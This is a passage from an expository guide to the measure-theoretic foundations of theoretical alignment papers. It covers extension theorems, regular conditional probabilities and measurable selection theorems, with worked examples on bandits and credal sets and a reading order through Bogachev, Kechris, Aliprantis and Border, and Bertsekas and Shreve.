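| | L0 R0: 3/16 | L0 R0 L1: 9/64; L0 R0 L0: 3/64 |

The probabilities are consistent if each prefix is as likely as all its one-step continuations together. Here 27/64 + 9/64 = 9/16, 9/16 + 3/16 = 3/4, and the other rows also add up. This always works for step-by-step sampling. If m(w) is the probability of the prefix w, π the policy and e the environment, then

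$$\sum_{a,o}m(wao)=m(w)\sum_a\pi(a\mid w)\sum_o e(o\mid w,a)=m(w).$$

Consistency can fail if someone specifies a distribution for each length separately. For example, suppose that under the distribution for length n, the lamp is lit at exactly one of the first n steps, chosen uniformly at random. Then the probability that the lamp is lit at step 0 is 1 under the distribution for length 1 but 1/2 under the distribution for length 2.

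We use Carathéodory's extension theorem to get a measure on all Borel sets. Besides additivity, the theorem requires that if events $B_1\supseteq B_2\supseteq\dots$ each depend on finitely many steps and have no history in common, their probabilities tend to 0. This condition always holds on the lever machine. Each $B_n$ is a finite union of prefix sets, so it is closed, and nested nonempty closed sets in a compact space have a common point (problem 1 of the self-test). Some $B_n$ must therefore be empty. The measure is unique because two measures that agree on all prefix sets agree on all Borel sets.

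### Two extension theorems

The rewards in Kosoy's thesis can be any number in [−1, 1], so events that depend on finitely many steps no longer have to be closed. For example, the events "the first reward lies strictly between 0 and 1/n" are nested and nonempty, but no history belongs to all of them. There are two standard ways to show that the probabilities of such events still tend to 0.

The *Kolmogorov extension theorem* starts from the distributions of finite prefixes. Let S be a Polish space, and for each n let $\mu_n$ be a Borel probability measure on $S^n$, with

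$$\mu_{n+1}(A\times S)=\mu_n(A)\quad\text{for every Borel }A\subseteq S^n.$$

Then there is exactly one Borel probability measure on $S^\omega$ under which, for every n, the first n coordinates have distribution $\mu_n$. The lecture notes *Kolomogorov's Theorem* prove this slowly for sequences of real numbers. The *MATH 275D notes* (2025) prove a version for any set of times, including continuous time.

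Let $X_0,X_1,\dots$ be any sets with σ-algebras. Suppose we have a probability measure on $X_0$ and, for each $n$, a Markov kernel from $X_0\times\dots\times X_n$ to $X_{n+1}$. By the *Ionescu-Tulcea theorem*, exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences agrees with step-by-step sampling on every finite prefix. The theorem requires no topology. If the kernels do not depend on the past, the result is the infinite product measure, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out.

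Both proofs suppose that every $B_n$ has probability at least some ε > 0 and then look for a history that lies in all of them.

The proof of Kolmogorov's theorem uses compactness to find the history. On a Polish space, every Borel set contains a compact set of almost the same probability. So each $B_n$ contains an event $C_n$ that is compact in the coordinates it depends on and whose probability is smaller by less than $\varepsilon2^{-n-1}$. The total probability lost in replacing $B_1,\dots,B_n$ with $C_1,\dots,C_n$ is less than $\varepsilon/2$, so $C_1,\dots,C_n$ have at least one history in common. Choosing one such history for each $n$ gives a sequence, and a diagonal argument gives a subsequence that converges in every coordinate. By compactness, the limit lies in every $C_n$ and hence in every $B_n$.

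For the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, we build the history one step at a time:

1. Let $f_n(x)$ be the probability of $B_n$ when the outcome of step 0 is x. The kernels supply this number for every x.
2. The functions $f_n$ decrease to a limit g. The average of each $f_n$ is at least ε, so by dominated convergence the average of g is too.
3. Some outcome $x_0$ therefore has $g(x_0)\ge\varepsilon$. If step 0 has this outcome, every $B_n$ still has probability at least ε.
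4. Fix $x_0$ and repeat the argument for step 1, step 2 and so on.
5. Each $B_n$ depends on finitely many steps. Once these are fixed, its probability is 0 or 1, and since it is at least ε, it must be 1. The history $x_0x_1x_2\dots$ therefore lies in every $B_n$.

*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) gives the best version of this proof for a newcomer, in about two pages, before describing how to check it by computer. Its statement of the theorem is slightly stronger than usual, because it yields a kernel that assigns a distribution over infinite continuations to every starting point, including those of probability 0. Cosma Shalizi's lecture notes, *Building Infinite Processes from Regular Conditional Probability Distributions*, contrast Kolmogorov's theorem, which assumes that the space is well behaved, with Ionescu-Tulcea's, which assumes that the conditional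 probabilities are.

On arbitrary measurable spaces, consistent distributions on the finite products need not extend to a measure on infinite sequences. The *MATH 275D notes* mention a counterexample that Andersen and Jessen published in 1948. One such construction uses sets $X_1\supseteq X_2\supseteq\dots$ in [0, 1] with no point in common, each so irregular that every Borel set containing it has length 1. Repeating a uniformly chosen point of $X_n$ n times gives a distribution on $X_1\times\dots\times X_n$, and these distributions are consistent. Under an extension, all the coordinates would be equal with probability 1, which is impossible because no point lies in every $X_n$. This doesn't contradict the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which requires a kernel for each step, because at some step too many points of $X_n$ are missing from $X_{n+1}$ for any kernel to copy them. Sets like these don't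 come up in models of agents.

### Which theorem the thesis needs

The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem naturally suits Kosoy's thesis, because a policy and an environment already give a rule for each step. The coordinates alternate between arms and rewards. The kernel for an arm puts probability 1 on the policy's choice, and the kernel for a reward is the environment's distribution for that arm. Kernels must be measurable, which explains why Kosoy requires policies to be Borel measurable. If a policy pulled L exactly when the first reward fell in some nonmeasurable set, the probability of pulling L at the next step would be undefined.

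One of the thesis's background models takes slightly more work. In each round, nature picks a vector $y_n$ without seeing the arm $x_n$, and the agent sees only the reward, which is the inner product of the two. The measure is on sequences of pairs $(x_n,y_n)$, but the policy takes arms and rewards as input. The map from pairs to arms and rewards is continuous, so composing the policy with it gives a measurable kernel on the pairs.

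Kolmogorov's theorem is the one to use when we know the prefix distributions but not a rule for each step. This was the case in the compactness proof for ΔX on the history space, where a diagonal argument gave the limits of the prefix probabilities. Carathéodory's theorem was enough in that proof because each step had finitely many outcomes, but it would not have been enough with a continuum of outcomes.

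Much of the thesis does not strictly require either theorem. Expected regret over N rounds is a sum of N expectations, each of which depends on finitely many steps. The measure on infinite histories matters for claims about the whole sequence. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) gives the example of a learner that queries a function at points of its choice, gets noisy values and tries to find the minimum. Proving that the queries converge to a minimiser with probability 1 requires a single probability space on which all of them are defined. Kosoy's forecasting theorem also concerns convergence with probability 1, so it requires such a space too.

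### Conditioning on what the agent has seen

An agent partway through a history needs the distribution of the rest of the history, given what has happened so far. On the lever machine, it can compute this by dividing probabilities. After L0, the probability that R1 comes next is (1/16)/(1/4) = 1/4. But if the first reward is uniform on [−1, 1], every particular value has probability 0, and dividing gives 0/0.

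Let μ be a probability measure on X × Y, where x is what the agent has seen and y is the rest, and let ν be the distribution of x. A *regular conditional probability* of y given x is a Markov kernel κ from X to Y with

$$\mu(A\times B)=\int_A\kappa(x,B)\,d\nu(x)\quad\text{for all Borel }A\subseteq X,\ B\subseteq Y.$$

So κ only has to give the right answer when averaged over any set of x, and it does not have to satisfy anything at an individual x. *Theory Disintegration*, a machine-checked development of the subject, uses this equation to define a *disintegration*. The word also refers to a more general result, in which the agent observes f(z) for some Borel map f on a Polish space. The measure then splits into one measure for each value of f, and almost every one of these gives probability 1 to the set of points z where f(z) equals that value.

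For a single event B, the Radon–Nikodym theorem gives the function κ(·, B), but only up to a set of x of probability 0. We also need κ(x, ·) to be a probability measure, so the probabilities of disjoint events must add up. For any one sequence of disjoint events, they add up for all x outside some set of probability 0. *Regular version of conditional distribution* (Pfaffelhuber, 2024) explains that this exceptional set depends on the sequence, and that there are uncountably many sequences. Together, the exceptional sets could cover every x.

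Polish spaces avoid the problem because countably many events are enough. Suppose y is an infinite history of the lever machine. For each finite history w, choose a function κ(·, [w]). The consistency condition

$$\kappa(x,[w])=\sum_{a,o}\kappa(x,[wao])$$

holds outside a set of probability 0. There are countably many w, so outside a single set of probability 0 the condition holds for all of them. For every remaining x, the prefix probabilities are consistent, and the extension argument from the start of this section turns them into a measure. For the exceptional x, any fixed measure will do. The same proof covers every Polish Y, since one can match its points with a Borel set of 0–1 sequences in a way that preserves Borel sets. Only this measurable structure matters, so the result holds on all standard Borel spaces, the class that *Some Notes on Standard Borel and Related Spaces* (2008)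 treats.

Without such a structure, regular conditional probabilities can fail to exist. Let N be a subset of [0, 1] such that neither N nor its complement contains a Borel set of positive length. We can extend the uniform distribution so that N takes up half of every interval. Suppose the agent observes the point x itself. For almost every x, κ(x, ·) must put probability 1 on {x}, so κ(x, N) is 1 if x is in N and 0 otherwise. But κ(x, N) must also be 1/2 for almost every x, because N takes up half of every interval.

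A measure may depend on a parameter, as the distribution over histories depends on the policy. We then want conditional probabilities that are jointly measurable in the parameter and the observation. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (Forré, 2021) proves a disintegration theorem for this case.

### Two versions that disagree

Suppose the first reading of the lamp is a brightness x, uniform on [0, 1], and the next reading is "lit" with probability x. One regular conditional probability is κ(x, lit) = x. Another is the same except that κ(0.37, lit) = 0.9. Both satisfy the definition, because changing a function at one point doesn't change its integral. But if the agent observes a brightness of exactly 0.37, the second version gives "lit" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.37. We could make a similar change at any brightness, so for every brightness the agent might observe, some valid version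 is badly wrong.

On a Polish space, this is the only way versions can differ. Two versions agree on each of countably many events for almost every x, so for almost every x they are the same measure. If a version is continuous in x and every open set of x has positive probability, it is the only continuous version, because two continuous functions that agree almost everywhere then agree on a dense set. In the example, the only continuous version is therefore the one with κ(x, lit) = x.

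Continuity doesn't help if it is unclear what the agent observed. Let x and y be two independent brightness readings, each uniform on [0, 1], and suppose the agent learns that they are equal. If it measured the difference y − x and got 0, the continuous version of the conditional distribution makes x uniform, with mean 1/2. If it measured the ratio y/x and got 1, x has density 2x and mean 2/3. The event x = y is the same in both cases, but the points near it form a strip of constant width for the difference and a wedge that widens with x for the ratio. We can therefore condition on an event of probability 0 only as one value of a specified observation.

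The choice of version does not affect theorems that hold with probability 1 under a single measure, but it can matter with credal sets. Under the uniform distribution, an agent that bets as if the chance of "lit" at brightness 0.37 were 0.9 loses nothing on average. But if the credal set allows every distribution of x, it includes the point mass at 0.37, and under that measure the agent faces the bad bet every time.

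A similar problem arises even with finitely many outcomes. If a policy always pulls L, the resulting measure on histories gives probability 0 to every history that contains an R, so it carries no information about what R would do. An agent choosing between policies needs that information. This is a good reason to define an environment as a kernel on all finite histories and actions, as Kosoy and Gelb both do, rather than try to recover it from a measure.

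Conditioning also doesn't commute with weak limits. Let x be uniform on [0, 1] and let y be its n-th binary digit. For every n, x determines y. But as n grows, the joint distribution of x and y converges weakly to one in which y is a fair coin toss independent of x. So when a compactness argument produces a limit measure, we generally can't infer its conditional probabilities from those of the approximating measures, and have to control them separately if we need them.

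### Where the books treat this

| Book | Kolmogorov extension | Ionescu-Tulcea | Regular conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogachev, volume 2 | Section 7.7 | Section 10.7 | Sections 10.4 and 10.6 |
| Aliprantis and Border, 3rd edition | Chapter 15, from p. 519 | No section | No section |
| Kechris | Exercise 17.16 | No section | Exercise 17.35 |
| Durrett, 4th edition | Appendix A.3 | No section | Section 5.1.3 |

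Durrett's treatment is the quickest, with about two pages each for the section on regular conditional probabilities and the appendix on Kolmogorov's theorem. Durrett uses Kolmogorov's theorem to build Markov chains, which works because the book assumes well-behaved state spaces. The notes *Regular Conditional Probability / Distribution* follow Durrett's section on regular conditional probabilities and give its definition in a convenient form.

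Kechris's section 17 is a compact account of measures on Polish spaces, and it leaves both theorems as exercises. It suits a reader who already knows the proofs and wants the statements in the language of descriptive set theory.

In Aliprantis and Border, Kolmogorov's theorem comes at the end of the chapter on probability measures, not in chapter 19, on Markov transitions. Chapter 19 covers repeated application of the same kernel, and in particular which distributions stay unchanged. The pages most relevant to credal sets start at p. 638, where the chapter turns to correspondences that assign each state a set of possible next-step distributions.

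Bogachev has the fullest treatment, with about 100 pages on conditional measures in chapter 10, and is the only one of these four books with a section that covers the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. Sections 7.1, 7.7, 10.1, 10.4 and 10.7 contain everything used above and total fewer than 40 pages.

### Is Bogachev worth the effort?

Bogachev's two volumes run to more than 1,000 pages. Volume 1 is a course on measure and integration, and he estimates that the part for beginners takes up about 100 of its pages. A newcomer who has worked through Axler or Durrett can skip Volume 1. Volume 2 is the relevant one, and it assumes a university course in functional analysis with some general topology.

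Chapters 6 and 7 are the foundation for the rest of volume 2. Chapter 6 covers Borel sets and *Souslin sets*, which are continuous images of Polish spaces, and contains almost no measures. Bogachev calls parts of it technically difficult and suggests consulting it as a reference when a later chapter requires it, which is better than reading it first. Chapter 7 is about *Radon measures*, for which every Borel set contains compact sets of almost the same measure. Every Borel probability measure on a Polish space is Radon, so a reader who works only with Polish spaces can avoid much of the difficulty by replacing "Radon measure" with "Borel measure" throughout.

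A review quoted on the publisher's page for Bogachev's book calls the treatment reader friendly and recommends that every graduate student of real analysis own both volumes. The book deserves the praise as a reference. It has a detailed index and more than 850 exercises with solutions, hints or references, and a circle marks the exercises that Bogachev recommends for self-study. But it is a bad first text for someone who wants to read alignment papers, since most of its theorems cover spaces that those papers never use.

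The generality is worth the effort when a space isn't Polish. For example, the space of signed measures in the first inframeasure posts has a weak topology that generally doesn't come from a metric. But the space is a union of countably many compact metric spaces, one for each whole-number bound on the norm, so it is Souslin and Bogachev's theorems apply. Bogachev has the results needed to put a prior over such objects and condition on evidence, and the other four books probably don't.

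## Continuous observations and measurable choice

The lever machine has only countably many finite histories, and every set of them is Borel, so every function on them is measurable. We can therefore choose a worst-case measure after each history without checking measurability. If the lamp's brightness can be any number in [0, 1], there are uncountably many histories of length 1. A rule that assigns a measure to each of them may not be measurable, in which case expected reward under the rule is undefined.

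This is the main reason to read Kechris's book. The whole-number counter is an easier case because it has only countably many finite histories, though a reader still needs the basic facts about Polish spaces for it.

Bertsekas (2012), in *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming*, shows the difficulty in a problem with two stages. An agent acts, sees a real number x, and then picks a second action u at cost g(x, u). The natural method is to work backwards. The lowest cost after x is

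$$J(x)=\inf_u g(x,u),$$

and the best first action minimises the expected value of J. Two things can go wrong. J may not be measurable, in which case it has no expected value. There may also be no measurable policy whose cost comes within ε of J(x) at every x, and then the agent may be unable to achieve the cost that the calculation promises. Neither happens if x has countably many possible values, because expectations are sums and the agent can choose u separately for each x. An agent with a credal set meets the same two problems when nature, rather than the agent, makes the second choice.

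### Projections of closed sets and Borel sets

J(x) < c exactly when g(x, u) < c for some u. The set of such x is the projection onto the x-axis of the set of pairs (x, u) with g(x, u) < c, so the measurability of J depends on whether projections of measurable sets are measurable.

If u ranges over a compact space, the projection of a closed set F of pairs (x, u) onto the x-coordinate is closed. Suppose points $x_n$ in the projection converge to x. Each $x_n$ has a partner $u_n$ with $(x_n,u_n)$ in F. By compactness, some subsequence of the $u_n$ converges to a point u, and (x, u) is in F because F is closed, so x is in the projection. This can fail if u ranges over the real line. The curve xu = 1 is closed, but its projection is the set of nonzero numbers, which is not closed. Such a projection is still Borel, because the line is a countable union of compact intervals and the projection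 is therefore a countable union of closed sets.

The projection of a Borel set need not be Borel, even when the second factor is compact. Henri Lebesgue published an argument in 1905 that such projections are always Borel, and Mikhail Souslin found the mistake about a decade later.

A *standard Borel space* is a set with a σ-algebra that is isomorphic to a Polish space with its Borel sets, meaning that there is a bijection between them that is measurable in both directions. Any two uncountable standard Borel spaces are isomorphic. The interval [0, 1], the real line and the lever machine's history space are therefore the same as measurable spaces, though the real line is the only one that is not compact. An *analytic set* in a standard Borel space X is the projection onto X of a Borel subset of X × Y, for some standard Borel space Y. Every Borel set is analytic. In Polish spaces, the analytic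 sets are the Souslin sets of Bogachev's chapter 6.

Let N be the space of infinite sequences of whole numbers. The counterexample uses the fact that every analytic subset of N is the projection of a closed subset of N × N.

1. List countably many open sets $U_0,U_1,\dots$ that generate the topology of N × N, and include the empty set. Let a sequence $a=(a_0,a_1,\dots)$ be the code for the closed set $F_a$ that remains after removing $U_{a_0},U_{a_1},\dots$ from N × N. Every closed set has a code.
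2. Let D be the set of sequences a for which some y has (a, y) in $F_a$. The pairs (a, y) with this property form a closed set, so D is analytic.
3. If D were Borel, its complement would be Borel and hence analytic, so it would be the projection of $F_b$ for some code b. Then b would lie outside D exactly when some y has (b, y) in $F_b$, which is exactly when b lies in D.

So D is not Borel. Because N and [0, 1] are Borel isomorphic, there is also a Borel subset of the unit square whose projection isn't Borel. If g is 0 on that subset and 1 elsewhere, then g is Borel but J is not.

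Expected values are still defined because analytic sets are *universally measurable*. A set is universally measurable if, for every Borel probability measure p, it differs from some Borel set only within a set of p-probability 0. Each p therefore extends to the universally measurable sets in exactly one way. Kosoy's forecasting paper uses these as its measurable sets.

### Two selection theorems

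Suppose each point t of a measurable space has a nonempty set F(t) of candidates, such as the worst measures after a history t. Two theorems give a measurable way to choose one candidate for each t.

The *Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem* requires each F(t) to be a closed subset of a Polish space and F to be *weakly measurable*, meaning that for every open set U, the set of points t where F(t) intersects U is measurable. The theorem then gives a selection that is measurable with respect to the same σ-algebra. If F is weakly measurable with respect to the Borel σ-algebra, the selection is Borel.

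The proof resembles Michael's proof of continuous selection but does not need convex sets. Fix a dense sequence $y_1,y_2,\dots$ in the Polish space. Let $f_1(t)$ be the first $y_k$ within 1/2 of F(t). Given $f_n(t)$, let $f_{n+1}(t)$ be the first $y_k$ for which some point of F(t) lies within $2^{-n}$ of $f_n(t)$ and within $2^{-n-1}$ of $y_k$. Each step depends only on whether F(t) meets certain open sets, so every $f_n$ is measurable. The functions converge, and the limit lies in F(t) because F(t) is closed. The selection can jump because this proof takes the first suitable point on a list, whereas Michael's takes averages.

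The *Jankov–von Neumann theorem* drops the requirement that the sets be closed. If X and Y are standard Borel spaces and P is an analytic subset of X × Y, there is a function f on the projection of P to X with (x, f(x)) in P for every x in that projection. This f is measurable for the σ-algebra that the analytic sets generate, so it is universally measurable. Shreve points out that f cannot always be chosen to be Borel measurable, even when P is Borel and its projection is all of X.

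Economists often use a third theorem, by Robert Aumann, which needs a fixed measure. *Carathéodory-type selection and random fixed point theorems for discontinuous correspondences* (2025) notes that neither Aumann's theorem nor the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem implies the other.

| Theorem | Candidate sets | How they may vary | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski | Nonempty, closed, in a Polish space | Weakly measurable | Measurable for the original σ-algebra |
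| Jankov–von Neumann | Nonempty, in a standard Borel space | The graph is analytic | Universally measurable |
| Aumann | Nonempty, in a Polish space | The graph is measurable, over a complete finite measure space | Measurable for the completed σ-algebra |

"Complete" means that every subset of a set of measure 0 is measurable. The Borel sets of [0, 1] with the uniform measure aren't complete until one adds those subsets.

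Papers use "measurable correspondence" for at least three conditions: weak measurability, the same condition with closed sets in place of open ones, and measurability of the graph. The first two are equivalent when the candidate sets are compact. For closed candidate sets, weak measurability implies a measurable graph, but the converse can fail. It helps to check which definition a paper uses before looking up a theorem.

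For worst cases, the most convenient result is the measurable maximum theorem. If the candidate sets F(t) are nonempty, compact and weakly measurable, and f(t, y) is measurable in t and continuous in y, then the maximum of f over F(t) is a measurable function of t, and some measurable selection attains it. *A Recursive Domain- and Objective-Adaptive Frank-Wolfe Algorithm* (2026) describes the theorem as the measurable counterpart of Berge's theorem. Replacing f with −f gives the same result for minima.

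### Choosing a prediction rule for every pool of inputs

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learners for tasks in which an input can have several correct labels, as a theorem can have several proofs. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard criterion for learning from finitely many examples.) Some of these learners take a pool of inputs and choose a prediction rule that satisfies certain constraints. The main proofs assume countably many inputs, so the learner can choose any such rule. An appendix extends the results to standard Borel input spaces, where the chosen rule must depend on the pool in a Borel measurable way.

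Let K be a compact metrizable space with closed subsets $C_1,C_2,\dots$, which represent the constraints. A sequence b of zeros and ones records which constraints are in force, and $K_b$ is the set of points in K that satisfy every constraint in force. Suppose a Borel map assigns to each pool S a sequence b(S), and $K_{b(S)}$ is never empty. Then, by Lemma 109, there is a Borel map that assigns to each pool S a point of $K_{b(S)}$.

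The proof has four steps:

1. For each j, the condition "$b_j=0$ or z is in $C_j$" defines a closed set of pairs (b, z). The pairs with z in $K_b$ satisfy all of these conditions, so they form a closed set too.
2. K is compact, so the projection of this set is closed. The projection consists of the sequences b for which $K_b$ is nonempty.
3. Each $K_b$ is compact. The *Arsenin–Kunugui theorem* concerns Borel sets of pairs (b, z) in which the points z paired with any given b form a countable union of compact sets. It says that the projection is Borel and that a Borel selection exists. So there is a Borel map from b to a point $z_b$ of $K_b$.
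4. Composing this map with b(S) gives the required choice.

For a small case, let K = [0, 1], with the two constraints $C_1=[0,\tfrac12]$ and $C_2=[\tfrac12,1]$, and always take the least admissible point.

| Constraints in force | Admissible points | Least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 1] | 0 |
| $C_1$ | [0, 1/2] | 0 |
| $C_2$ | [1/2, 1] | 1/2 |
| Both | {1/2} | 1/2 |

The rule picks 1/2 if $C_2$ is in force and 0 otherwise. It is Borel because the pools for which $C_2$ is in force form a Borel set. It needn't be continuous, since a slight change to the pool may bring $C_2$ into force.

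Taking the least point also works for infinitely many constraints on [0, 1]. The least point of $K_b$ is at most t exactly when $K_b$ meets [0, t], and the set of such sequences b is closed by the argument in step 2. For a general K, there is a continuous map q from the Cantor set, a closed subset of [0, 1], onto K. We can pull the constraints back along q, take the least admissible point of the Cantor set, and apply q to it. This proves the whole lemma without the Arsenin–Kunugui theorem, so a newcomer can follow the appendix after reading Kechris's section 4.

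Hanneke and colleagues use the lemma twice. In the first case, the learner knows the correct labels of all but one input in the pool, and the rule's expected number of mistakes must stay below a fixed bound for each pattern of label sets that some hypothesis produces on the pool. In the second, the learner has seen one correct label for some of the inputs, and its predictions on the rest must be correct with high average probability for every hypothesis that survives a consistency test. Both cases allow the label probabilities to add up to less than 1, because with infinitely many labels, a limit of probability vectors that sum to 1 can sum to less, so those vectors do not form a compact set. The learner assigns the missing probability afterwards.

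The lemma requires the map b(S) to be Borel, which is an extra assumption about the class of hypotheses. A constraint applies when some hypothesis produces a given pattern, so the set of pools where it applies is a projection along the whole class, which need not be Borel. Hanneke and colleagues therefore assume that, for each pattern, the set of pools on which some hypothesis produces it is Borel. This holds for every countable class of Borel hypotheses. The learner only has to select a point of K measurably, not a hypothesis.

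### Choosing a worst case for every input

In Gelb's proofs, moving a maximum over measures inside an expectation over histories is easy because there are finitely many histories of each length. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, prove a version of this step for a continuum of inputs. They train image classifiers on partly specified labels, such as "at least 70% probability of cat". For each input x, the annotation allows a closed convex set Q(x) of distributions over finitely many labels. They call the map Q a *credal Markov kernel*.

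Fix the distribution of x, and let M be the set of joint distributions of input and label whose conditional label distribution lies in Q(x) for almost every x. Wang and Chau show that M is a weakly compact credal set. For a classifier whose losses are measurable and satisfy an integrability condition, they also show that

$$\max_{P\in M}\mathbb{E}_P[\text{loss}]=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_{q\in Q(x)}\text{loss}(x,q)\Bigr],$$

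where loss(x, q) is the expected loss at x if the label has distribution q. The left side can't exceed the right, because no joint distribution does worse at any x than the worst q in Q(x). For the reverse, someone has to pick a worst q for every x and combine the choices into one joint distribution, which requires a measurable choice. The measurable maximum theorem supplies it.

Suppose the lamp's first brightness x is uniform on [0, 1], and the chance that it is lit at the next step lies between x/2 and x. An agent predicts "lit" if x > 1/2 and "dark" otherwise, and loses 1 if it is wrong. The worst chance is x when x ≤ 1/2 and x/2 when x > 1/2, so the worst expected loss is

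$$\int_0^{1/2}x\,dx+\int_{1/2}^1\Bigl(1-\frac x2\Bigr)dx=\frac18+\frac5{16}=\frac7{16}.$$

Reversing the two choices gives the best case, 3/16. The worst choice is discontinuous, dropping from 1/2 to 1/4 at x = 1/2, so a theorem about continuous selections could not have given it.

A worst measure exists even though the loss also jumps at x = 1/2. Weak compactness guarantees one only for continuous losses, but here the distribution of x is fixed and there are finitely many labels, so the loss only needs to be measurable in x.

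M can fail to be compact if Q(x) is not convex. Suppose Q(x) contained only "certainly lit" and "certainly dark". Then M would contain, for every n, the joint distribution in which the n-th binary digit of x determines whether the lamp is lit, but not the weak limit of these distributions from the previous section, a fair coin toss independent of x.

The proof that M is nonempty omits a step. Wang and Chau define measurability of Q through its graph, then apply the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem, which requires weak measurability. Because Q(x) is compact, its intersection with any open set U is a countable union of compact sets. By the Arsenin–Kunugui theorem, the set of x for which this intersection is nonempty is therefore Borel, so Q is weakly measurable.

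If labels could be any real number, Q(x) might be closed but not compact, and a Borel graph would guarantee only a universally measurable selection. That would be enough for a single distribution of x, because the selection equals a Borel function outside a set of probability 0. If the distribution of x also ranged over a credal set, this set could change with the distribution, so one would have to use the universally measurable selection itself.

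Continuity and measurability serve different purposes in such arguments. Caprio (2025), in *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction*, checks both for a method that outputs a set of likely values. Upper hemicontinuity rules out sudden outward jumps of the set when the data change slightly, and measurability makes the set a well-defined random object, so that events involving it can be assigned probabilities.

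### What to read, and where to stop

| Topic | Kechris | Aliprantis and Border, 3rd edition | Bertsekas and Shreve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Borel spaces | Section 12 | – | Section 7.3 |
| Analytic sets | Section 14 | Chapter 12 | Section 7.6 |
| Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski | Theorem 12.13 | Theorem 18.13 | Semicontinuous costs only, section 7.5 |
| Measurable maximum theorem | – | Theorem 18.19 | Semicontinuous costs only, section 7.5 |
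| Jankov–von Neumann | Theorem 18.1 | Aumann's version, Theorem 18.26 | Section 7.7 |
| Arsenin–Kunugui | Theorem 18.18 | – | – |

In Kechris, sections 3 and 4 on Polish and compact spaces come first, followed by sections 12, 17 and 18. Together they take up 51 of about 350 pages. Section 14 adds four pages, with the definition of analytic sets and a proof that some aren't Borel. Part E of section 17 covers ΔX with the weak topology. Parts A and C of section 18 are enough.

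The statements in Kechris are exact and the proofs are short, but many facts that a newcomer would want explained appear as exercises. The book works best for looking up a particular theorem. *Classical Descriptive Set Theory; Corrections and Updates* (Kechris, 2026) fixes several small errors in these pages. For instance, Theorem 12.13 needs the Polish space to be nonempty, and the proof of Theorem 18.6 needs one more sentence. The list also links to shorter proofs of some results.

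For a paper that chooses worst cases from compact sets, chapter 18 of Aliprantis and Border is usually the quicker reference. *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (2015) takes five of its facts about correspondences from that chapter. The same material is chapter 17 in the 1999 edition, so *Constant curvature metrics for Markov chains* (2017) cites the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem as 17.13.

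Bertsekas and Shreve wrote chapter 7 of *Stochastic Optimal Control* (1978) for people who want to prove that good policies exist. The chapter starts from metrizable spaces and ends with the selection theorem that solves the two-stage problem. They work with cost functions g for which the set {g < c} is analytic for every c. Minimising over u preserves this property, and so does taking expectations under a Borel kernel. Proposition 7.50 then gives a universally measurable policy that attains the minimum wherever one exists and elsewhere comes within ε of the infimum J(x), provided J(x) is finite.

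For most newcomers with a control problem, this chapter is a better place to start than Kechris. It proves that analytic sets are universally measurable (Corollary 7.42.1) without the infinite games that Kechris uses in section 21. Its main limitation for this purpose is its brief treatment of correspondences. In the book, "Borel space" means a topological space homeomorphic to a Borel subset of a Polish space, so it has slightly more structure than a standard Borel space. A scan of the book is free, and Bertsekas's appendix gives a short overview of the same ideas.

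Shreve and Bertsekas (1978), in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control*, distinguish three kinds of assumption. Countable probability spaces remove every measurability question. Semicontinuous models have optimal Borel policies. Borel assumptions alone guarantee only Borel policies that are optimal, or nearly optimal, for almost every starting state under a chosen distribution. The compact setting usually satisfies the semicontinuity conditions, so it is worth checking them before looking for a selection theorem.

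The November and September papers don't use Kechris's material on Baire category, Polish groups, partition theorems, infinite games or the Borel hierarchy. They also don't use chapters IV and V, which cover complements of analytic sets and the sets obtained from them by further projections. Readers of an alignment paper who have reached ranks on co-analytic sets or axioms about infinite games have almost certainly gone further into the theory than they need to. They would do better to return to the paper and check whether the candidate sets are compact and the function to be maximised is continuous in the choice.

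Agents that reason about worst cases are an exception when no continuity is assumed. Such an agent can guarantee more than c from a starting point exactly when *there is* an action such that, *for every* response, the reward is high enough. In the definition of the set of these starting points, "for every" gives the complement of a projection, and "there is" then projects that complement. The usual axioms of set theory don't settle whether all sets of this form are universally measurable. *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control* (2022) therefore assumes an extra axiom, analytic determinacy, for its results on minimax control. Kechris introduces that axiom in section 26.

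## A reading order and how to test each stage

The right reading order depends on which paper the reader wants to read. Someone interested in the bandit papers can skip all five books, but someone who wants to check every proof in the inframeasure posts will need to read about 200 pages first.

### Three routes

All three routes assume that the reader passes at least four problems of the entry self-test and knows Carathéodory's extension theorem.

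The finite route relies on two books outside the five. Stephen Boyd and Lieven Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* covers convex sets and separating hyperplanes in finite dimensions. Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* covers regret and the probability inequalities used to analyze it. The Polish route continues from the end of the compact route.

| Route | Stage | Reading | Pages | Builds on |
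|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Convex sets | Boyd and Vandenberghe, sections 2.1–2.5 | 30 | Linear algebra |
| Finite | Bandits | Lattimore and Szepesvári, chapters 4–7, 19 and 20 | 75 | Basic probability |
| Compact | Convergence | Billingsley, sections 1, 2 and 5 | 25 | Entry self-test |
| Compact | Distance | Villani, chapter 6 and the duality statements in chapter 5 | 25 | Convergence |
| Compact | Sets of measures | Aliprantis and Border, pp. 109–118, 197–212 and 555–570 | 42 | Distance |
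| Compact | Histories | Marion's proof of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem; Durrett on Kolmogorov's theorem and regular conditional probabilities | 6 | Carathéodory's theorem |
| Polish | Duality | Aliprantis and Border, the remaining pages that lead to Theorem 15.11 | 110 | Sets of measures |
| Polish | Conditioning | Bogachev, sections 7.1, 7.7, 10.1, 10.4 and 10.7 | 40 | Histories |
| Polish | Selection | Kechris, sections 3, 4, 12, 14, 17 and 18 | 55 | Convergence, sets of measures |

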